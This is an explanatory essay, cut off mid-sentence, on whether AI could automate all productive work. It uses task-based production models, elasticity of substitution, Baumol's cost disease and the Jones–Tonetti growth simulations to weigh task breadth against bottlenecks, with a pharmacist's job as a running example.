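# Could AI automate all productive work? Task breadth, capability thresholds and adaptability

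## Production as a set of tasks

Full automation would mean that machines could do every productive task for no more than it costs to have a person do it. Some technology executives and economists now think something close to this is a real possibility, at least for office work, because artificial intelligence (AI) has improved so quickly. Others expect people to stay necessary for decades. The two sides often fail to address each other's claims, partly because they argue about "work" as a whole, while machines usually take over parts of a job rather than all of it at once.

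Economists break production into tasks. A task is a unit of work that contributes to output and that a firm can assign to a person or a machine, and a job is a bundle of tasks. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025), a survey of this approach, uses the smartphone as an example. Producing one involves designing it, making the chip, battery and screen, assembling them, checking the quality, keeping the accounts, and advertising and selling the phone. Technology and wages determine whether craft workers, unskilled workers, robots, or people working with computerised equipment assemble the phone.

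Earlier models did not include this choice. They assumed that every new technology made a whole class of workers, or capital (machines, buildings and software) in general, more productive. In these models, a technology favouring skilled workers would widen inequality but always raise the real wages of the less skilled. However, the real wages of less-educated workers in the United States stagnated or fell over several decades, which is a large part of why economists moved to task-based models.

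### A pharmacist's job, taken apart

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Pharmacists*, its guide to the occupation, lists nine typical duties. A pharmacist

- fills prescriptions to the amount the physician ordered
- checks each new medicine against the patient's allergies, conditions and other drugs
- explains to patients how to take and store it
- gives vaccinations
- advises on general health
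- sorts out billing problems with insurers
- supervises technicians and interns
- keeps patient and pharmacy records
- teaches other health workers about drug therapies.

Most of this is work with information, but giving a flu shot is not. Neither is mixing a customised medicine by hand, which some pharmacists also do when filling prescriptions.

The list of a pharmacist's tasks could easily be longer or shorter. "Filling prescriptions" might be split into counting, labelling and a final check, and economics has no rule for how finely to divide tasks. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call tasks the "building blocks of work" and say that one can define them broadly or narrowly. So a statement such as "AI can do 80% of a pharmacist's tasks" means little unless we know how the tasks were listed and weighted. Weighting all nine duties equally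 would count an occasional talk to nurses as much as filling prescriptions, which takes up most of the day. It is better to weight each task by its cost, so task breadth here means the cost-weighted share of all productive tasks that AI can do.

In the basic model, each task goes to whoever can do it at the lowest cost, which for a worker is the hourly wage divided by how much of the task they complete in an hour. The median pharmacist earned $66.10 an hour in 2024, so a billing problem that takes a pharmacist six minutes costs the pharmacy about $6.60 in wages. The median pharmacy technician earns less than a third as much, so a technician who needs three times as long is still slightly cheaper. To take over this task, software would have to cost less than the technician.

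### Automation and augmentation

Automation means that a machine does a task in place of a person. When the machine only helps the person do it, economists speak of augmentation. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the difference with electricians. An electric cable stripper lets an electrician finish an installation sooner, and that is augmentation. A robot that installs the cable by itself is automation. (Ethernet and fibre optics did something else: they created wiring work that called for new expertise.)

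Two studies can agree on what a piece of software does but classify it differently because one looks at tasks and the other at jobs. Suppose software takes over all of a pharmacy's record-keeping, which gives the pharmacist more time for patients. A study of tasks will count this as automation because the software does the whole task, while a study of jobs may count it as augmentation because the software helps the pharmacist with the job.

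Technology described as "augmentation" isn't necessarily good for workers. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu and colleagues warn against applying the term to every technology that works alongside people. A tool that makes workers faster at a task they already do can lower their wages if demand for that task rises little when it gets cheaper. For example, a pharmacy has a limited number of billing problems, so a tool that halves the time each one takes also halves the hours the pharmacy needs for them.

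AI companies use "augmentation" and "automation" more narrowly, to describe how a person interacts with a model. *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (Axios, 2025) reports that Anthropic classed 57% of the use of its model Claude as augmentation, where the AI collaborates with the user, and 43% as automation, where it performs the task directly. Anthropic (2026) found slightly more augmentation in February 2026 than in November 2025. These figures describe conversations and automated requests. Asking Claude to draft a letter counts as automation even if no one would otherwise have been paid to write it, so the 43% provides very little information about how many tasks AI has taken over from people.

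### Able, cheaper, in use

People often conflate three claims about a task: that AI can do it, that AI can do it more cheaply than a person, and that firms use AI for it.

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* uses a small bakery to show that a task AI can do may still be too expensive to automate. A computer-vision system could take over checking the quality of ingredients, which makes up roughly 6% of a baker's tasks. With five bakers at $48,000 a year each, the bakery could save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. The same system might pay for itself in an industrial bakery, where workers spend many more hours on checking. Across the US economy, the researchers behind the example judged 80% of vision tasks technically feasible to automate, but found automation cost-effective for only 23%, measured by workers' compensation.

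The 23% figure is now out of date, because it is based on 2022 wages and on firms paying to customise their own systems. When the researchers assumed instead that one supplier served a whole industry at competitive prices, the share rose to as much as 88%. Today's general-purpose models, which many firms rent from a few suppliers, look more like the second case. The gap between the two results is still a good reason to distrust any forecast that considers what AI can do but not what it costs.

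Use can also lag behind ability. In March 2026 a separate Anthropic study compared ratings of what language models could do with what people were using Claude for. Raters had marked the task of authorising drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies as fully feasible. Anthropic thought the rating was correct but had never observed Claude doing the task. Adoption for such tasks may be delayed by the law, the need for particular software, or a requirement that a human verify the result. In computer and mathematical occupations as a whole, language models were rated as able to do 94% of tasks, while people were using Claude for 33%.

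Both numbers are easy to mistake for the share of tasks that machines do in place of people. The 94% comes from 2023 ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues of whether a language model, sometimes with extra software built on it, could at least halve the time a task takes. That is far short of replacing the person. The ratings also predate several generations of models. The 33% covers only the use of Claude and gives augmenting uses half weight.

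### Substitutes and complements

Two tasks are substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other. A pharmacist can explain a medicine at the counter or by telephone, so more calls can make up for fewer conversations at the counter. Two tasks are complements when each depends on the other. For example, keeping perfect records doesn't help a patient who came in for a vaccination if no one gives it.

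Most pairs of tasks lie somewhere in between, and economists measure where with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, the quantity of it that firms use, relative to the other, rises by about σ percent. Suppose AI halves the cost of one task and leaves the cost of the other unchanged.

| σ | Quantity of the cheaper task, relative to the other | Spending on the cheaper task, relative to the other |
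|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | falls by half |
| 0.5 | rises by about 41% | falls by about 29% |
| 1 | doubles | unchanged |
| 2 | quadruples | doubles |

When one task gets cheaper, its share of total spending falls if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1 and rises if it is above 1.

In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people and machines are perfect substitutes within a single task once the technology exists. Across tasks, they assume an elasticity of substitution between 0 and 1, which makes tasks complements. They acknowledge that the first assumption is a simplification because robots, for instance, need programming and maintenance, which the model treats as further tasks that people do. Under these assumptions, a machine can completely replace a pharmacist at checking drug interactions, but no number of these checks can substitute for a vaccination.

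### Productivity and the labour share

Economists often discuss the effects of automation using two economy-wide measures, total factor productivity (TFP) and the labour share. TFP is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a pharmacy fills 5% more prescriptions with the same staff and equipment, its TFP has risen by 5%. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. The rest goes to the owners of capital.

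Both appear in the simplest model of automation, which the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998 and which Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, take as their starting point:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and A is TFP. The exponent α reflects the share and importance of the tasks that machines already do. It equals capital's share of income, so the labour share is 1 − α. If α is one third, workers receive about $67 of every $100 the economy produces. If automation pushes α up to one half, they receive $50.

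A smaller share need not mean lower pay. If output had also grown by half, workers would be getting $75, up from $67. In the task approach, according to *Tasks at work*, automation always reduces the labour share, and it can, but need not, reduce the real wages of the workers it displaces.

Zeira's formula implies that the growth rate and capital's share of income should rise as automation spreads, but both stayed roughly constant over most of the twentieth century. The formula in effect sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 1. Aghion and colleagues fit the record better by treating tasks as complements, so that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

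### What "all work" covers

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, traces many disagreements among economists to their assumptions about whether general-purpose AI will eventually do nearly all economically valuable tasks more cost-effectively than people. Economists who assume it will can predict much lower wages and employment, while those who assume it won't tend to predict modest effects.

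The standard model cannot settle whether all productive work could be automated. *Tasks at work* assumes that every group of workers has some tasks that no machine and no other group can do. Acemoglu and colleagues need this condition, or something like it, because output in the model could otherwise become infinite. The assumption is harmless for studying the last forty years, but it rules out full automation from the start.

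People who forecast that AI will do "all" or "most" work mean different things by those words. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't require AI to outperform humans at all work, and it leaves out cost. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, describes a camp of "alarmed" forecasters whose claim concerns white-collar professions over roughly the next decade. They expect construction and food service workers to be safe for the immediate future. The table lists this claim and OpenAI's definition alongside the measures above.

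| Source | Which work | What AI must achieve | Does cost count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's definition | Most economically valuable work | Outperform humans | No |
| Bengio and colleagues | Nearly all economically valuable tasks | Do them more cost-effectively than people | Yes |
| "Alarmed" camp in Tawil | Most tasks in most white-collar professions | Complete them | As a separate step, adoption |
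| Ratings used by Anthropic | Listed tasks of about 800 present US occupations | At least halve the time taken | No |
| Brookings | 414 present-day vision tasks | Match the accuracy of the workers who do them | Yes |

Physical work is the most obvious difference. An AI that could do all of a pharmacist's screen work would satisfy the alarmed camp's claim but could not give an injection.

Task lists also cover only work that already exists. The ratings and the vision study both start from one such list, O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what people in each occupation do. A list from 2005 would not have included data scientists, because the title was only coined in 2008. AI might learn to do every task on today's list and still face new tasks that appear later.

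The capability threshold also depends on whom the AI is compared with. Matching the workers who now do a task, as in the vision study, is a lower standard than beating the best of them. An AI as good as the median pharmacist could take over much routine dispensing while a hospital still employed its specialist in cancer drugs.

Full automation, in the demanding sense relevant here, means that AI can do physical as well as mental tasks, and future as well as present ones, at no more than a person's cost. Whether AI gets there depends on task breadth (how many tasks it can do), capability thresholds (how well it must do them before using it becomes worthwhile or changes how firms organise production) and adaptability (how quickly and cheaply it becomes competent at an unfamiliar task). If task breadth fell just short, with AI doing eight of the pharmacist's nine duties for next to nothing,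 the pharmacy would still need somebody to give the vaccinations. How far that one duty holds back everything else depends on σ.

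## Why the tasks left to people limit output

Suppose each of the pharmacist's nine duties takes a ninth of the day, and machines take over eight of them at no cost, leaving only vaccinations. The pharmacist can then give vaccinations all day. If every customer needs all nine services in fixed proportions, the pharmacy can serve up to nine times as many people. Faster software can't raise that limit, so the pharmacy would have to find someone else who can give vaccinations to serve more.

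Few tasks have to be done in strictly fixed proportions, though. Economists use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) to work out how far doing more of some tasks can make up for doing less of others.

### The production function

Y = A · [a₁X₁^ρ + a₂X₂^ρ + … + aₙXₙ^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- Y is output.
- A is productivity that applies to all tasks alike.
- X₁ is how much of task 1 people or machines do, X₂ how much of task 2, and so on up to the last task, n.
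- a₁, a₂ and so on are weights, which are larger for more important tasks.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution. "Constant" means that it is the same for every pair of tasks and at every quantity.
- ρ (rho) is σ rewritten in a form that makes the formula shorter. It is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1.

The formula is easiest to read at σ = 0.5, where ρ is −1:

Y = A / (a₁/X₁ + a₂/X₂ + … + aₙ/Xₙ)

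Each task adds a term to the denominator, and doing more of the task shrinks its term. But a term can't shrink below zero, so once plenty of a task is done, doing more barely raises output, and the other terms determine output. If a task isn't done at all, its term becomes infinite and output falls to zero.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) call such tasks "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. In their simplest example, an economy with infinite amounts of every task except one produces exactly as much as it has of that one task.

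### What happens when some tasks become free

How much output rises depends on whether the workers who used to do the tasks that are now free can do other work. In the simplest case they don't, so the amount of each other task done stays the same.

In a competitive market, a firm pays for each task what one more unit of it adds to output. It follows from the formula that a task's share of total cost equals its share of the sum in square brackets. So if a group of tasks has cost share s, it also makes up a share s of that sum. When these tasks become free and unlimited and σ is below 1, their terms shrink to zero and the sum falls to (1 − s) times what it was. Output is the sum raised to the power 1/ρ, which is the same as −σ/(1 − σ), so output rises by the factor

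(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers what would happen if the United States had infinite software today. Software is about 2% of GDP. With σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1, so output would rise by a factor of 1/0.98, making Americans only about 2% richer.

In this example, people only get more of what software already does. The example leaves out any tasks that free software would take over from people, which could matter much more than the 2%. It also assumes that the people who used to write the software would produce nothing else.

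The second case drops that last assumption. Suppose that people do every task at the start, that all tasks are equally important, and that workers are spread evenly across them. Then a fraction f of the tasks becomes free, and all the workers move to the rest. The free tasks drop out of the sum, which multiplies output by (1 − f)^(−σ/(1−σ)), just as before. In addition, each remaining task now has 1/(1 − f) times as many workers, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − f). Together, output rises by the factor

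(1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

| Tasks that become free (f) | Output when σ is near 0 | Output when σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The column for σ near 0 shows the case of fixed proportions, as in the pharmacy example. Computer scientists know this case as Amdahl's law. If a fraction of the work can't go any faster, the total gain approaches one divided by that fraction as the rest speeds up. The essay *AI's Most Important Number Has Never Been Measured* applies this law to AI.

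Output stays finite at any f below 1, and most of the gain comes from the last tasks. In an economy with σ = 0.5 and an initial output of 1, automating the first half of the tasks adds 3 to output. Going from 50% to 90% adds another 96, and going from 90% to 99% adds 9,900. So even if AI is on its way to doing everything, the gains from the first half of the tasks may look disappointing. Jones similarly argues that growth will speed up a lot only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

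Partial automation can still have large effects. In the table, automating 90% of tasks is enough to raise income per person a hundredfold, which would take about 230 years at 2% growth a year. But the table assumes that every displaced worker can do the remaining tasks as well as the people already doing them. That assumption is optimistic, since an accountant can't quickly become an electrician. If no one can move to a different task, automating 90% of tasks raises output tenfold at σ = 0.5 and hardly at all when σ is near 0.

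### If tasks were substitutes

When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so the terms for free and unlimited tasks become infinite instead of vanishing. Output is then unlimited as soon as a single task becomes free, and no task is essential. (The same holds for output at exactly σ = 1, although every task is still essential there.)

No machine is free, so a finite example is more informative. Suppose tasks making up half of all costs become much more plentiful while the amounts of all other tasks stay the same.

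| σ | Output if half the tasks become 100 times as plentiful | Output if they become 10,000 times as plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2.00 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

Making AI another hundred times more productive at the tasks it can already do would raise output by about 1% if σ = 0.5, but by far more if σ = 2. Anyone who expects ever better AI to cause explosive economic growth while people still do half the tasks is in effect assuming that σ is at least 1.

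### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described a version of this problem in 1967. Sectors whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those whose productivity grows slowly, including many services, take up more of it.

This happens because both kinds of sector hire from the same pool of workers. When factories become more productive, they can pay more, and schools have to raise pay too or lose their teachers. But a teacher still needs about an hour to teach an hour's lesson, so lessons become more expensive relative to televisions, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. If people don't cut back much on lessons, they spend a growing share of their income on them.

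The 2023 Gradient essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates the effect on growth with an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't help with construction, the economy might only double in size. The CES formula gives almost exactly this result if the two sectors start with equal costs, σ is 0.5 and no writers become builders. If writers could become builders, the economy would grow to about 3.3 times its original size. The essay also cites US evidence from Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson that uneven innovation across sectors has slowed overall productivity growth.

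Aghion and colleagues combine Baumol's insight with automation. In their model, machines do a fraction β of tasks and people do the rest. Capital K is spread evenly over the first group and labour L over the second:

Y = A · [β(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Two forces then affect capital's share of income. Automating more tasks raises it, because more of production uses machines. But as capital accumulates, the goods that machines make get cheaper, and since σ is below 1, spending on them falls as a share of the total. Which force is stronger depends on how quickly automation proceeds, and Aghion and colleagues say that economists don't know enough to settle this.

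They show that the two forces can balance. If machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do each year, the economy gets ever closer to full automation without reaching it. If that fraction is 1% and σ is 0.5, output grows by about 2% a year in the long run, which happens to be close to the US average since 1870. In their own example, capital's share of income starts at zero, rises, and levels off at about one third. Workers still receive around two thirds of income when they do almost none of the tasks, because the tasks they do are the scarce ones.

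So steady growth and a stable labour share, which Zeira's formula couldn't explain, are compatible with automation that will eventually cover nearly everything. Past stability is therefore weak evidence that automation has been unimportant.

### Research has weak links too

Economists who expect AI to cause explosive growth usually base that expectation on AI doing research. Better AI would produce more ideas, including ideas for better AI. Aghion and colleagues point out that Baumol's argument also applies to research, and that growth may not become explosive if people remain essential to part of the process.

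The Gradient's example is a project with two steps, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If AI does only the summarising, researchers still have to pipette before they can write the next paper. The economist Matt Clancy, quoted in the essay, concludes that unless AI can automate everything, "we get no acceleration at all".

Automating 90% of research tasks could increase research effort tenfold or a hundredfold, but if the share then stays at 90%, the increase happens only once. For research to keep accelerating, AI has to keep taking over more of the remaining tasks, or something else has to make people faster at them.

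Recent models let AI progress shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of complementary tasks. In this model, better technology both gets more research out of each unit of compute (the computing resources used to train and run AI) and shrinks the share of tasks left to people. When σ is below 1, those tasks limit what the first effect can achieve alone, while the second effect removes them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. These models still treat tasks as complements, and differ from the pessimistic ones mostly in how fast the share left to people shrinks.

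### What happened with computers

Computing is the best historical test of the weak-link argument because no other input has become so much more plentiful. According to Jones, people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

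This comparison alone proves little, because computers do only some tasks and a hundred-millionfold rise in output was never likely. The share of income that goes to computers is more informative. If σ is below 1, that share should fall as computers get cheaper. Jones and Tonetti report that in the US private business sector this share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. In an earlier talk, *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) gave lower figures with the same pattern.

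The fall after 2000 is what the formula predicts for σ below 1. It is stronger evidence because computers were also spreading to new tasks, which should have raised the share. In the 1990s, that spread may have been the stronger force, which would explain the rise. But because the two effects together can explain either a rise or a fall after the fact, the chart supports a low σ without giving its value. The data also come from a 2024 release, too early to include much of the spending on AI data centres.

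AI might not repeat this history for a more basic reason. Computers became vastly better at a fairly narrow range of tasks, so s stayed small. If AI can do most office work, the relevant share is much larger than 3%, and the main question becomes how many tasks are left to people.

### What is the value of σ?

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They don't estimate it from data on tasks. Instead they start from studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour, which they report as follows:

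- a 2022 meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues argues for a mean estimate of 0.3
- Young finds 0.4 to 0.5
- Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7.

Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as upper bounds on σ. When wages rise, firms can make more use of the tasks that machines already do and can hand more tasks to machines. The studies measure both responses, but σ covers only the first.

The choice of σ makes a large difference:

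| σ | Software becomes free (2% of costs), nothing else moves | Half of all costs become free, nothing else moves | 90% of tasks become free, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | up 0.5% | up 19% | 18 times |
| 0.3 | up 0.9% | up 35% | 27 times |
| 0.5 | up 2% | up 100% | 100 times |
| 0.7 | up 5% | up about 400% | about 2,150 times |

Jones's own examples fit different rows. The software example matches σ = 0.5. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) reports another calculation from his essay, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, amounting to 50% of economic inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives this result at σ = 0.2, but at σ = 0.5 GDP would double. The 19% figure therefore depends on the elasticity, and it matches the case in which the replaced workers don't produce anything else.

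All these estimates also come from ordinary changes in wages and the cost of capital. The formulas apply them to tasks that become free, and σ may not stay constant over so large a change.

How researchers define the inputs can matter even more. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ between compute and the work of researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They reasoned that if firms use much more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, the two must be good substitutes. Using data for 2014 to 2024, they put σ at 2.58, well above 1.

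They then measured compute by the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest models. Raw compute had become much cheaper, but these experiments had become more expensive because the models had grown so much. With this measure, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies almost perfect complements.

Neither number deserves much confidence, because there are only 27 observations and research compute is assumed to be a third of training compute at every firm in every year. Still, the same firms' choices looked like substitution or complementarity depending on how the input was defined. The same problem must affect estimates for the whole economy, where tasks are much harder to define.

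Some economic models avoid this limit by treating AI and labour as perfect substitutes. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that this requires an elasticity of substitution far above existing estimates. But the same paper notes that the elasticity between labour and machines as a whole depends on how many tasks machines can do. The existing estimates come from a period when machines could do far fewer tasks, so the elasticity could still rise.

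### Can firms design the weak link away?

A pharmacy that can't automate injections might one day sell the vaccine as a pill. That would remove the weak link without anyone building a robot that can give injections.

Jones and Tonetti allow for this kind of redesign. Their list of tasks is fixed, but each task can have many "procedures". Farmers have always had to till the soil, for example, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. A new procedure makes people or machines more productive at the task, and firms use the cheapest procedure. In this view, the pill is another way to automate vaccination, and σ stays the same.

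The disagreement is about how quickly such procedures will appear. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that firms would have strong incentives to aim their research at the bottlenecks. The formula supports this, since doubling what people can do in the remaining tasks doubles the output of the whole economy once all other tasks are free. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) similarly finds that when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, capital investment goes disproportionately to the tasks with little data, where machines lag.

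Coey also questions the assumption that machines either replace people at a task or don't help with it at all. If AI makes electricians or nurses faster at the tasks they keep, those tasks limit output less, even if no more tasks are automated.

These objections make Jones and Tonetti's approach look somewhat too pessimistic. But incentives to save labour don't always produce inventions that do so. Health care and education have offered large rewards for labour-saving ideas for decades, yet their relative prices have risen. Redesign can also be slow. Jones notes that factories had to change their layout before they benefited from electricity, and that such changes took decades. AI might shorten the design work, but the factories would still need to be physically rebuilt.

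### Will people buy something else?

Consumers could also avoid weak links by spending less on what remains expensive. If a house costs as much as ever and entertainment is almost free, people might choose a smaller house and more entertainment.

So far they haven't done this on a large scale. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* notes that households spend many times more on housing, transport and health care than on computers and software, despite decades of rapid progress in computing. Part of the reason may be that people want more health care as they get richer, whatever it costs. In that case, the rising share of spending on services makes σ look lower than it is. The economy would still depend on sectors where productivity grows slowly, though, because AI would also make people richer and so increase their demand for these services.

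If most growth comes from investment, the tasks that serve average households may not be the ones that limit output. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a response to Jones, accepts that dementia care and professional sports may resist automation, but argues that Elon Musk's companies could expand without either. An economy that built mostly robots, power plants and data centres would depend on different tasks from one that served households, and those tasks might be easier to automate. For such an economy to raise total output without limit, machines would have to do every task its production requires, including construction and repairs.

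Bayesian Investor expects robots to reach that level around 2030, and says that σ "ceases to matter" once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is right about dependence on people but too strong about growth, because energy, land and raw materials would still be scarce and σ would still determine how much they held back output. As for human labour, the blogger attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to how soon machines can do general-purpose physical work.

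## What past automation implies about the pace of change

The speed of past automation is one guide to how soon machines will do the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimated that speed for the United States since 1950 and then simulated what would happen if automation continued. In their main simulation, growth speeds up so slowly that income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its present trend. A second simulation assumes that machines of every kind improve as fast as computers have, and income approaches infinity by about 2060.

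These figures come from the two economists' March 2026 draft, which they call preliminary. Some differ considerably from those in their January draft.

### Measuring automation with ChatGPT

No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to produce estimates. For each sector, they had it list 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. They averaged the estimates, weighting every task equally.

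The average for the private business sector rises from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, a figure the paper calls the automation rate. The rate was about 4% in computer manufacturing. It has fallen slightly since 2000 for private business as a whole, but has risen substantially in software.

These estimates are the least reliable part of the work. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. In their published instructions for car-making, they ask for the fraction of farms that have automated each task, apparently left over from the version for agriculture. The lists also leave out tasks that appeared after 1950, so the 81% is a share only of the kinds of work that already existed by then.

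### Machines improve faster than people

A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as the person doing it, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. If a pharmacy moves its billing to software on the day the software costs the same as the technician, the gain comes in later years, provided the software keeps getting cheaper while the technician's speed would have stayed about the same.

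Jones and Tonetti therefore split the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead

- Machines' lead is how much faster productivity grows in the tasks machines do than in the tasks people do.
- Baseline growth is people's own improvement at their tasks, plus everything else that raises productivity, such as better products.

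From 1950 to 2023, total factor productivity (TFP) in the private business sector grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share of income averaged 35%. That leaves two unknowns, baseline growth and machines' lead in productivity growth, which can be estimated separately using the automation rate. When machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on the remaining ones, which raises output per worker. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7% adds 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percentage points a year, to growth in output per worker. Output per worker, adjusted for changes in the labour share, grew by only 2.3% a year, so automation can account for all of that growth, and baseline growth comes out at −0.1%. Machines' lead must then be about 3.6 points a year. In the other sectors, it ranges from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers.

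By these numbers, people hardly improved at the tasks that were not automated. This is less surprising given that the data already exclude gains from education. For example, a graduate without a computer probably inverts a matrix about as fast today as in 1950.

The calculation also assumes that the tasks machines take over next have higher labour costs, on average, than the other tasks people still do. Jones and Tonetti justify this with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Long calculations, for example, are easy for machines but take people many hours, so firms spend a lot on them. If the assumption holds, machines' true lead is at least 3.6 points. If machines instead started with tasks that use little labour, automation would explain less of past growth and the lead could be smaller. Nobody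 has yet tested the assumption against data on individual tasks.

The automation rate matters even more. If the true rate were half of what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. So the evidence that machines have improved much faster than people across the whole economy depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of past automation.

### If automation had stopped in 1950

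Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks, the private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023. With no new tasks to offset the falling cost of the old ones, capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero instead of rising to 42%, so machines would have been improving only at tasks that made up a negligible part of costs.

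This thought experiment assumes that inventors would have improved machines just as quickly if machines had taken on no new tasks. The economists concede that research would presumably have shifted in that case.

The size of the effect also varies with σ. In January, with σ at 0.5, Jones and Tonetti put the loss at 134%, meaning productivity would have fallen. With σ at 0.1, the March figure drops to 57%. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk the two gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half. By all these figures, automation is a major source of growth, but the January draft's phrase "essentially all" is too strong for the newer ones.

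### Three futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Research produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks and raise output, and a fixed share of that output pays for more research. This loop speeds up growth, but weak links slow it down, and so does the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Research spending has to grow by 3% for the stock of ideas to grow by 1%. Jones and Tonetti also assume that people improve at their tasks by 0.5% a year, a number they chose by introspection.

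They run the model with three assumptions about the last tasks and two about how fast machines improve. "Continuing the past" uses the private business sector's lead of 3.6 points a year. The fast version applies the computer sector's 9.5 points to the whole economy. Jones calls this version "Moore's Law everywhere", after the decades-long trend of putting more transistors on a chip.

| What happens to the last tasks | Workers' share of income in the long run | Long-run growth, continuing the past | Long-run growth, Moore's Law everywhere |
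|---|---|---|---|
| Machines take over all of them | 0% | Explodes, but not within 75 years | Explodes, with infinite income by about 2060 |
| About 3% of tasks stay with people for good | 100% | Falls to about 0.5% a year | Falls to about 0.5% a year |
| The human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero | Just under two thirds | Climbs very slowly towards 19% a year | Explodes |

In a model, growth "explodes" when its rate keeps rising until income becomes infinite at a definite date. No real economy could have infinite income, so the date only marks when the model stops being usable.

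In the second row, workers end up with all the income because machine-made goods become almost free. The economy then grows only as fast as people get better at the tasks they keep, such as rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class.

If past trends continue, these differences won't show for about 75 years. In a simulation from Jones's May 2026 slides, growth rises in all three cases from 2.0% a year to 2.3% in 2040, 2.6% in 2060 and 3.0% in 2080. Income per person is 4% above trend in 2040 and 15% above it in 2060. Even if machines will eventually do everything, people in the simulation would see little unusual within a working lifetime.

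If machines of every kind improve as quickly as computers have under Moore's Law, the May figures for growth are 4.7% a year at the start, 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040, when income reaches 3.2 times its trend. (The March figures were 4.2%, 6.1% and 9.6%.) But the simulation starts in 2020, and actual US growth since then has averaged far less than 4.7%. It makes more sense to count the simulation's years from whenever all machines start improving that quickly, which puts the explosion about forty years after that point.

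The drafts differ mainly because the economists lowered σ. A lower σ means concentrating workers on fewer tasks raised output less, so the same history implies a smaller lead for machines.

| | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Machines' lead in private business, at least | 6.2 points a year | 3.6 points a year |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 | 134% | 87% |
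| Income above trend in 2060, continuing the past | 19% | 13% |
| Long-run growth if the human share shrinks towards zero | Explodes | 19% a year |

The last row changed completely, but the 2060 figure moved by only six points. In the slow simulation, σ therefore has a large effect on the distant future but a small one on the next few decades.

### Why the acceleration is slow

Whether growth explodes in the third case depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi), which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If Φ is below 1, each round of the loop from ideas to output to more ideas is weaker than the last, and growth settles at a steady rate. If it is above 1, each round is stronger. They show that, approximately,

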